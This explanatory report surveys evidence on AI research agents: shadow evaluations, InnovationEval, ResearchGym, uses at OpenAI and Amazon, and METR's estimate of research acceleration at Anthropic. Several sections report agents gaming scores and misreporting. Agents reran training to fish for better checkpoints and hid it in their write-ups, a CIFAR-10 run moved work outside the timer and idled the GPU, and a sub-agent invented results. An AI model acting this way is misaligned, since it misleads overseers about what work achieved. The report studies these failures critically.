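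The comparison exaggerates the difference in ability because conferences had already selected the human papers, and they favour new methods that beat a baseline, while the agent studies were unselected. A fairer comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. The human papers scored only 0.39 points out of 10 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. The agent papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour, although the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. However, two Gemini models gave these scores from the text alone, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the same project failed a basic check that used scrambled text. The small gap in novelty is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

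The agents did not build long lines of research by working together. Their citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on the approach that led early instead of exploring others.

### Agents that choose their own question

People chose the topics for the 936 agents. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, instead gave an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol only a broad area: societal problems that it could study with open data. The agent had to list recent technologies, look for fields where they made a new kind of judgment possible, and write at least twelve candidate questions. It discarded questions whose answers followed from definitions and questions that someone had already studied with the same technology. GPT-6 Astra then criticised the best five, and the agent chose one.

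Fujimura reports all five runs of the finished system, not a selection. Each run produced a complete paper on a laptop without research advice from people, and Claude Opus 5.5 re-ran each study before the agent revised it. Other AI reviewers, who read only the papers, judged them at or near workshop level. No panel of human experts assessed whether the research questions were new, so the results are better evidence of autonomy than of originality.

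The 13 earlier development runs show that a person's instructions can strongly shape an agent's choice of research questions. When the instructions named future research agents as the readers, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed mostly questions about language models and research practice. In a run limited to computer science, 7 of 15 candidates concerned storage, caching and similar constraints, apparently because the agent was working under such limits. Seven of the 15 also matched candidates from the previous run, which the agent could not see. After Fujimura removed the restriction and added one sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about subjects such as water, energy and health. Fujimura also changed other instructions between runs, so these comparisons were not controlled.

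Agents have produced clearer examples of originality in mathematics. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that chose their own approaches to a set of existing problems, with no central coordinator. They obtained results new to the literature on five problems, including new arrangements of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central one in eleven dimensions. They also wrote theorems explaining how some of the constructions worked. Such results are easier to assess than a machine learning paper because mathematicians can compare them with known records and check the constructions with a program.

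People can verify a new result without understanding it, too. The newsletter issue *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes mathematicians who are trying to extract a readable argument from a computer-checked proof that no one yet understands.

### Predicting which experiment will work

An agent that can generate ideas easily still has to decide which ones to test with a training run. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) tested this with 288 ideas for eight tasks from past machine learning competitions. Three models proposed and implemented changes to a working program. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 added a second model and averaged the two models' predictions, which reduced the error score from 0.432 to 0.361.

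Five models then predicted the new score for each idea from the task, the existing code and its score, and the proposed change. Bansal and colleagues had usable results for 269 ideas. They summarised each model's accuracy by R², which is 1 when predictions follow the outcomes perfectly along a straight line and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, R² also gives the value of choosing the idea that the model ranks highest:

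expected gain from the model's first choice = √R² × gain from the best idea

The best model's first choice would on average deliver 70% of the largest available gain (√0.49 = 0.70), with both gains measured relative to the average idea.

| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction | Expected share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
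| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

These predictions are good enough to help decide which experiments to run first. More reasoning made the three strongest models more accurate, raising Claude Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49, and the models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. But accuracy varied widely between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra's R² at 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. All five models also underestimated large changes, so their predictions would make an unusually good idea look more ordinary than it was.

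The test may have been easier than choosing among real research ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, to balance the outcomes, and telling a harmful change from a helpful one may be easier than ranking several promising ones. The competitions are also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of successful solutions. In *TASTE*, where models chose between safety research proposals that had no measured result, the best model agreed with the experts on only 60% of pairs.

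## Tests against results that human researchers reached

Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict the effect of small changes to a program. Other evaluators give agents a larger problem that a research team has already worked on, hide the team's solution, and judge the agent's work against it. Sometimes the original researchers grade the agent's paper, and sometimes a program runs the agent's method and compares the method's score with the published one.

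### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses shadow evaluations, in which an agent takes on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot have memorised the findings or look them up. The graders have spent months on the same question, so they usually know it better than conference reviewers would.

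The questions came from two papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026. The first question was whether researchers can split a language model's persona, its stable habits of behaviour, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The second was about models such as TabPFN, which read labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of new rows without further training. These models can lose accuracy when new data differ from the old, and users may not have the correct labels needed to detect the loss. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use some property specific to this kind of model.

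The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for graphics processors (GPUs), its own virtual computer and access to the web. It could hand work to sub-agents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished PDF. It could also send drafts to three outside reviewing programs.

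The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing and compiled their papers. The one technical obstacle people had to remove was a bug in OpenClaw. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Their predictions about the quality of the research were closer, with a median estimate of a 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

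### What the agents did with six days

The agent on the personas question set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. The first gave basic positive results, and after five hours the agent dropped the other two. It had aimed to show that a trait trained into the model would carry over to other behaviours, but it gave up that claim when an early test found no such effect. It then used much of its computing time to confirm the negative result on more models. A later comparison between its method and a rival with the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim.

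The agent on the TabPFN question considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh approach it wrote a paper arguing that information from inside the model gives such an alarm no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. This alarm beat two existing detectors on artificial changes to the data, but its AUC fell from 0.76 on those changes to 0.60 on real ones.

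Both agents' first ideas impressed the graders, who noted that the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But each agent started with its most ambitious idea and discarded one idea after another following weak tests, so it ended up with its least interesting one. Agents had been similarly hasty in pilot runs, so Kirgis and colleagues had required the agent to explore for 48 hours before it began writing, unless a sub-agent declared the exploration sufficient.

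Neither agent was short of resources. One used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 41%, although both could check their spending at any time. When both submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rejected, the researchers gave them an extra day, which is included in the six days. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge time because they learned from human writing. An agent can rewrite a paper many times in a few hours, while a person can do little more than polish it.

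### Criticism that led only to caveats

The agents' reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later raised.

| Paper | The grader's objection | The agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may detect the topic instead of the trait |
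| TabPFN | A few failures do not prove that no method works | Six failed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The paper has no original positive contribution | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications until the text accurately described how little they had found. They did not gather better data or return to an abandoned idea. The reviews mixed serious faults with many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents also cited favourable early verdicts from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside programs and the one that barely distinguished accepted from rejected human papers in the ResearchArena study.

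The reviewer saw only bad papers, so these reviews do not show that it could recognise good research. A reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them all too. It was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work that the human graders rejected outright.

Kirgis and colleagues say the agents mainly lacked judgment and creative problem-solving, while some co-authors think the agents became fixed on an early belief. The test's design may have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing. Reporting a negative result was the easiest way to meet that requirement.

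The researchers read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking (raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose). The agents started with marketable claims but gave them up when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases a sub-agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught each one. Seven of the eleven collaborators who answered had expected the agents to pick out favourable results.

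### A second model and the limits of the test

OpenClaw might have held the agents back, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Unlike in the first run, the agent spent its money too quickly. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left for a larger experiment or for writing. It improved on the first run by finding a dataset with a real change in the data. But its experiments were again too small, and it reported a negative result with no new contribution.

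Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an agent had written the work, had their own preferred answers and were co-authors of the evaluation. Nobody asked a researcher new to either question to attempt it in six days, so the test compares the agents with a conference's standard, not with a person working under the same limits. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the project, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and the paper says this could have affected their choices. They released the reviews, the survey answers and the logs for the paper that has since become public. More time would probably not have changed the verdict, since the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, and neither Claude agent used all of its budget.

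In an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan say they plan to repeat shadow evaluations regularly and want people who disagree with them to join the core team. They plan to cover more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, in the next round. For now, the closest evidence on newer models comes from *Into the Unknown*, in which scientists also supplied unpublished research directions. No agent, including GPT-6 Astra, met all of the scientists' conditions. In the logs, agents showed similar weaknesses. They checked their own work leniently, seldom backtracked, and reduced the scope of the task without being asked.

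### The method that InnovationEval hid

Scoring results with a program can make the comparison depend less on graders' opinions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) and which the models had never seen.

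SDPO belongs to post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text. A common approach at this stage is to have the model attempt many problems, check its answers with a program, and make the successful answers more likely. Its weakness is that each whole answer gets only one score. Long code with one wrong symbol can receive the same zero as a page of nonsense, and the model can't determine from the score which symbol was wrong.

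SDPO gets more information from a failed attempt:

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. The scaffold adds feedback to the prompt, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt.
3. With this feedback in view, the same model goes back over its first attempt and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
4. Training moves the model's original probabilities, without the feedback, towards the new ones.

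Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. Here the teacher and the student are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has seen the feedback. In simplified form, the signal for each token is:

signal = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.6 to a wrong number it wrote in a loop. After reading the error message, it gives that number a probability of 0.1. The signal is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes the wrong number less likely. The signal is close to zero for tokens whose probability hardly changes, so the model learns which part of the answer to change.

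*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method. The model uses criticism to write a corrected second attempt, then learns to produce answers like the corrected one on its first attempt. With both methods, the trained model no longer needs the feedback.

### How much of the gain the agents reached

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. It then measured how much of SDPO's improvement over the baseline each agent had matched:

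share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and a slower method can score higher just because it uses more computing time. When the evaluators compared scores after similar training times and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from the model's prior knowledge of existing methods. A longer report with the same title, by Owen (2026), puts Claude Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement.

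Both agents exaggerated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, which is the after-the-fact selection that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cited from this test. Their logs show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the network that happened to score well. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Both agents also wrote at length about mechanisms of their own that had little effect, and barely credited the earlier work they had drawn on.

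GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved differently in the shadow evaluation, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. One plausible reason is that only InnovationEval gave it a score to raise. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one task of each kind.

Newer models are harder to assess because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of its score to memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate trial, the evaluators gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still scored below the published result. The agents therefore had trouble implementing SDPO even when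 they had the right idea.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human method. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score. Epoch AI also chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, so the comparison leaves out the many human projects that fail. A fair estimate of how often agents match researchers would have to count those failures.

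### ResearchGym and the run that beat a published method

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used five papers that leading conferences had highlighted in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code and left the data, baselines and scoring program. The topics ranged from splitting scientific text into tokens to learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 for model use per attempt.

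The agent beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs. Each task had several parts, such as testing the method on different datasets, and on average the agent produced valid results for 26.5% of them. On the main part of each task, its score averaged 39% of the published method's, or 76% when counting only the best of three runs.

Such percentages can make a poor result look respectable. On the task about learning without forgetting, the baseline in the agent's starting code reached an accuracy of 86.8%. The agent's best run lowered this to 80.4%, which is still 91% of the published method's 88.0%. The run would have a negative score on InnovationEval's measure, which counts only the gain over the baseline.

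The successful run needs a similar qualification. Its task was to explain which parts of a sequence, such as a medical recording, led a network to its prediction. Both main measures track how much the prediction changes when a program removes the parts the explanation picks out. The program replaces them with average values for one measure and with zeros for the other. A larger change is better.

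| Method | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Published method | 0.463 | 0.602 |

The agent beat the published method by 27% on the first measure but fell 13% short of it on the second, where it also did worse than the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues average the two ratios of agent score to published score and report that the agent did 7% better overall. The claim that the agent surpassed the human solution therefore depends on giving the two measures equal weight.

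The researchers resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, but most made no further progress. A hint about the idea behind the human result did not bring the agent up to the baselines either. In one reinforcement learning task, the hint described a network that generates artificial experience for a program to learn from. The agent understood the idea, but its generator never produced any data. The agent's final score was 71, against about 4,100 for the published method.

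The agent's own ideas were also repetitive. In more than 20 attempts at the task on learning without forgetting, every method, with names such as "CoSiLoRA" and "ELoRA", combined a small set of trainable weights with a penalty for changing important ones. The baselines in the starting code seem to have influenced this choice.

Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex did better, averaging 62% of the published scores, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 24%. Both had twice the time and money of the original runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried the template-free AI Scientist, but it did so poorly that they moved its results to an appendix. All these models date from 2025, and current ones would probably complete more of the work. *InnovatorBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2026), another test from the same period, found similar impatience and poor resource management in agents running on models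 such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.

### Where agents do well

Agents do much better when the aim is to improve a number and each attempt is cheap. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. In outline, it works like this:

```
repeat:
    change the training code
    train the model briefly and measure the loss
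    keep the change if the loss fell; otherwise undo it
```

The LessWrong post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Karpathy as saying that the agents' adjustments are "real" but not yet ground-breaking research. Successful changes included new settings for the AdamW optimiser and a multiplier in the network's attention mechanism. Changing the random seed also lowered the loss, but this did not improve the method. Karpathy found the agents "cagey" when he wanted open-ended ideas.

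Speed-training contests, in which competitors try to train a network to a fixed standard in the shortest time, work on the same principle. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched through ways of training NanoGPT, a small language model, and beat the project's human baseline.

Another contest is to reach 94% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset as fast as possible on a single GPU. Claude Fable 5 cut the best public time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, an improvement of 7.6%. It trained first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on larger ones, and finally at the full size of 32 by 32. The early steps took less time, which more than made up for the extra training the network needed. People had long used this technique on a larger image dataset, but no public entry in the CIFAR-10 contest had used it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered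 the idea but never tried it, and neither improved on the record.

Anthropic has applied agents to measurable problems in AI safety. Its Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher ran agents in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it outperformed a limited human baseline.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues followed with *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that agents can find useful methods once people have defined a failure and a way to measure it, but weaker evidence that they can choose which failures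 matter. That choice takes the kind of judgment that models mostly lacked in *TASTE*.

### What a score gives an agent

With a reliable score, an agent does not need good judgment about each idea, because it can try many and keep those that work. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

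Suppose 2% of an agent's ideas work. If it can test 200, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works. If each test takes a day and it can run only five, the chance is less than 10%. Someone with better judgment, whose ideas work 30% of the time, would have an 83% chance with five tests.

An agent can also use a score to decide when to abandon an approach. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, but a rejection does not show which of several new directions would do better. The agents also had to choose datasets for a fair test, and the human graders heavily criticised those choices. In a speed-training contest, the organisers choose the dataset, the hardware and the required accuracy in advance.

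The benchmark in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) falls between the two kinds of task. Agents have 12 hours for each of 25 machine learning problems and must devise their own ways to measure progress. A hidden test then scores the result, which lets evaluators compare agents objectively without giving the agents a number to follow during the search. None of the five models tested reached the top level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average of 0.523 on a normalised scale, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

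The distinction between measured and open-ended tasks does not explain every result. Agents did badly on InnovationEval and ResearchGym even though both used numerical scores. No agent met all the conditions on any research direction in *Into the Unknown*, although only about half of the directions explore a question with no single measure. Results also depend on how long each attempt takes and how much the method has to change. In autoresearch, an agent can test a small change quickly and keep any gain. The agent needed a substantially new method to match SDPO, and each attempt required a much longer training run.

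Google's ScientistTwo beat most of the published results it started from. It had the published method's working code and a measured target, and it cost thousands of dollars per paper, compared with $10 of model use for a ResearchGym run. Given these differences, its much better results are compatible with ResearchGym's. They also come from the system's own developers.

### How agents game a score

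An agent that tries to raise a score will also find ways to do so without improving the method. In the CIFAR-10 contest, the scoring program Claude Fable 5 worked with measured a 22% speedup, but this fell to 7.6% after people removed the changes that had not made training faster. Fable 5 had moved some data preparation outside the timed period. It had also resubmitted essentially the same code to try to get a faster machine, and left the GPU idle for 60 seconds to cool it so it would run faster.

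Some of this began after the agent had said it was finished and the scaffold prompted it to keep improving. It had run out of legitimate ideas, but the instructions still rewarded a lower time. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for real speedups, so it apparently recognised the difference.

The evaluators closed these gaps by counting preparation time, standardizing the type of machine and running the final program 200 times. Each remedy addresses a trick that someone had already noticed. The Agentic Scientist's developers likewise found only through a manual audit that an agent had changed the evaluation method on a mathematics task.

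Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. R&D World reports the three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
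|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours, with a margin from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

### Whether measured progress is enough

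How much these limits matter depends on how much of AI research consists of measurable tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor of s and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If agents do half the work a hundred times faster, research becomes only about twice as fast, because people still need the same time for the other half. If agents do 90% of the work at that speed, research becomes about nine times as fast. The overall effect of a hundredfold gain in tuning training code therefore depends on how much of the rest of the research agents can also speed up.

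Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Companies might make most of their progress by improving measurable things such as training efficiency, in which case an agent's inability to write a good NeurIPS paper would matter little. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that agents can speed up such work but doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress. They add that limits on computing power and other obstacles may slow progress even if agents overcome their current weaknesses.

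METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that, by August 2026, the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but the discovery of optimisations had not accelerated dramatically. The data cover only public discoveries, and METR thinks AI companies may well be making others that they do not disclose.

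## Use of research agents inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies give agents work they need done, so company records show how agents perform outside tests. But an agent can complete many tasks and still leave a person to finish the project. A company can also finish more projects without improving its models any faster, for instance if it runs short of computing power.

### Tasks at OpenAI

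In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met this goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

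OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median user in the research organisation used models so much that a day's use would have cost an outside customer more than $600, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures don't measure results, since an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful.

A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), comes closer to measuring results. Among tasks researchers gave agents that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000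 a day.

For the September figures, OpenAI used an agent to classify tasks as successes or failures, and grouped them by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. These may be easier than the rest, because an agent can often check its own work on them. OpenAI acknowledges that success rates are hard to validate. According to the September post, people had intervened at least once over the previous six months in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

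The 46% is a share of the tasks researchers chose to hand over, not of all research work. If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, the rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. It would understate the agents' improvement if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents got better.

The 46% success rate on single tasks is also weak evidence of how agents perform on whole projects. If a project needs five tasks of this size and each has an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete all five unaided about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). In practice a researcher can step in after a failure, so the agent may still save time on most projects even if it finishes few of them alone.

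High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output in the September data. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. Agents have taken over more of the troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one ended its sessions to work on other system improvements.

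### What GPT-5.6 Sol did for Luna

In OpenAI's best-known example of a larger piece of work, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a small model, Luna. A researcher prompted Sol through Codex to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. At the launch, OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

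Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later said that most of the configuration came from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it to the smaller model and ran the job. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

The saving was substantial, and the company needed the resulting model. But people had decided to build Luna and assigned the job to Sol, which started from a training recipe that already worked. The case resembles improving a published method more than inventing one. On InnovationEval, where the task was to develop a new post-training method, Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

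### Twelve weeks of experiments at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes the failures that occur in daily use more fully. Chandran, Kim and colleagues applied Karpathy's autoresearch loop to two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system and ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks.

The more compute-intensive part represents each book as a list of numbers, so the system can recommend books whose numbers are close. The main measure, Recall@6, is how often the six nearest books include the customer's next purchase. Engineers had spent four weeks reaching 3.79%. Each new experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, compared with five minutes on one GPU in Karpathy's original.

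At that price, ordinary mistakes were expensive. A bug made one job process 70 million texts on a single GPU for more than ten hours while the other GPUs sat idle. The team first added a reviewing agent that described faults for the main agent to correct, but it returned unreadable messages 14 times in a row. The main agent also put the same forbidden file operation back into its code six times and kept making small changes to an approach that had stopped improving.

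These failures led to a design with three agents:

- The **Researcher** writes a complete training program for each experiment.
- The **Code Fixer** corrects that program directly before it runs, instead of sending comments back. On its first use it fixed 14 faults.
- The **Criticizer** intervenes only when five experiments have brought too little improvement, and suggests a different direction.

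| Set-up | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| Engineers' baseline | 3.79% |
| One agent, changing settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| One agent, rewriting the code | 4.17% |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| All three agents | 6.90% |

The Criticizer's most useful suggestion was to stop adjusting the model and give it better information about which books people buy together. Recall@6 then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. But the rows of the table are successive stages of one project, so later set-ups also benefited from earlier discoveries. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the extra agents from that of more experiments. The 6.90% is also the best result from 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the baseline.

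The Researcher made one useful discovery without being asked. Only about 17% of the books had purchase data, and the engineers' version left out the rest. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and added a way to place the other books by their text descriptions. It could do so because its instructions included statistics about the data.

In the second part of the project, one agent ran much less resource-intensive experiments on sorting books into nested groups. The agent found that it could raise the main score, which measured the similarity of books within a group, by making the groups smaller. Eventually many groups held a single book and were useless for browsing. People restricted the number of levels and added other measures. The agent never met all three of the resulting targets in 15 runs, and a person then designed a solution outside the model. The agent also forgot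 its failures, testing a training length of 100 passes at least six times although it had been instructed not to.

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineering. Their estimate appears to count wasted runs and repeated tests as time saved, so the true figure is probably lower. They measured both systems on stored data, and trials with customers were still under way. The study is good evidence that agents can improve a working system's scores over several months, with people choosing the goals, but it does not yet show that customers get better recommendations.

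### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this shows whether AI companies are improving their models faster overall. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When code is easier to write, people also write code that was not worth the effort before.

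The most detailed outside evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free model use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

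METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
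|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Also, a doubling in points per year means the rate of progress doubled only if each point on the index represents the same amount of improvement.

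In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. The contribution of AI then works out as:

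pace due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the earlier rate

Even if the 80% is exactly right, replacing 1.9 with METR's low and high figures, 1.3 and 3, gives a result between 1.2 and 2.6.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's access and independence make its conclusion more credible than a company's own announcement, but the public evidence supports "faster than before" much better than it supports the factor of two or the 80%.

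### The case for further acceleration

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, their pace must more than double to double the overall rate of progress. For example, if methods and computing power each supplied half of past progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

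Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

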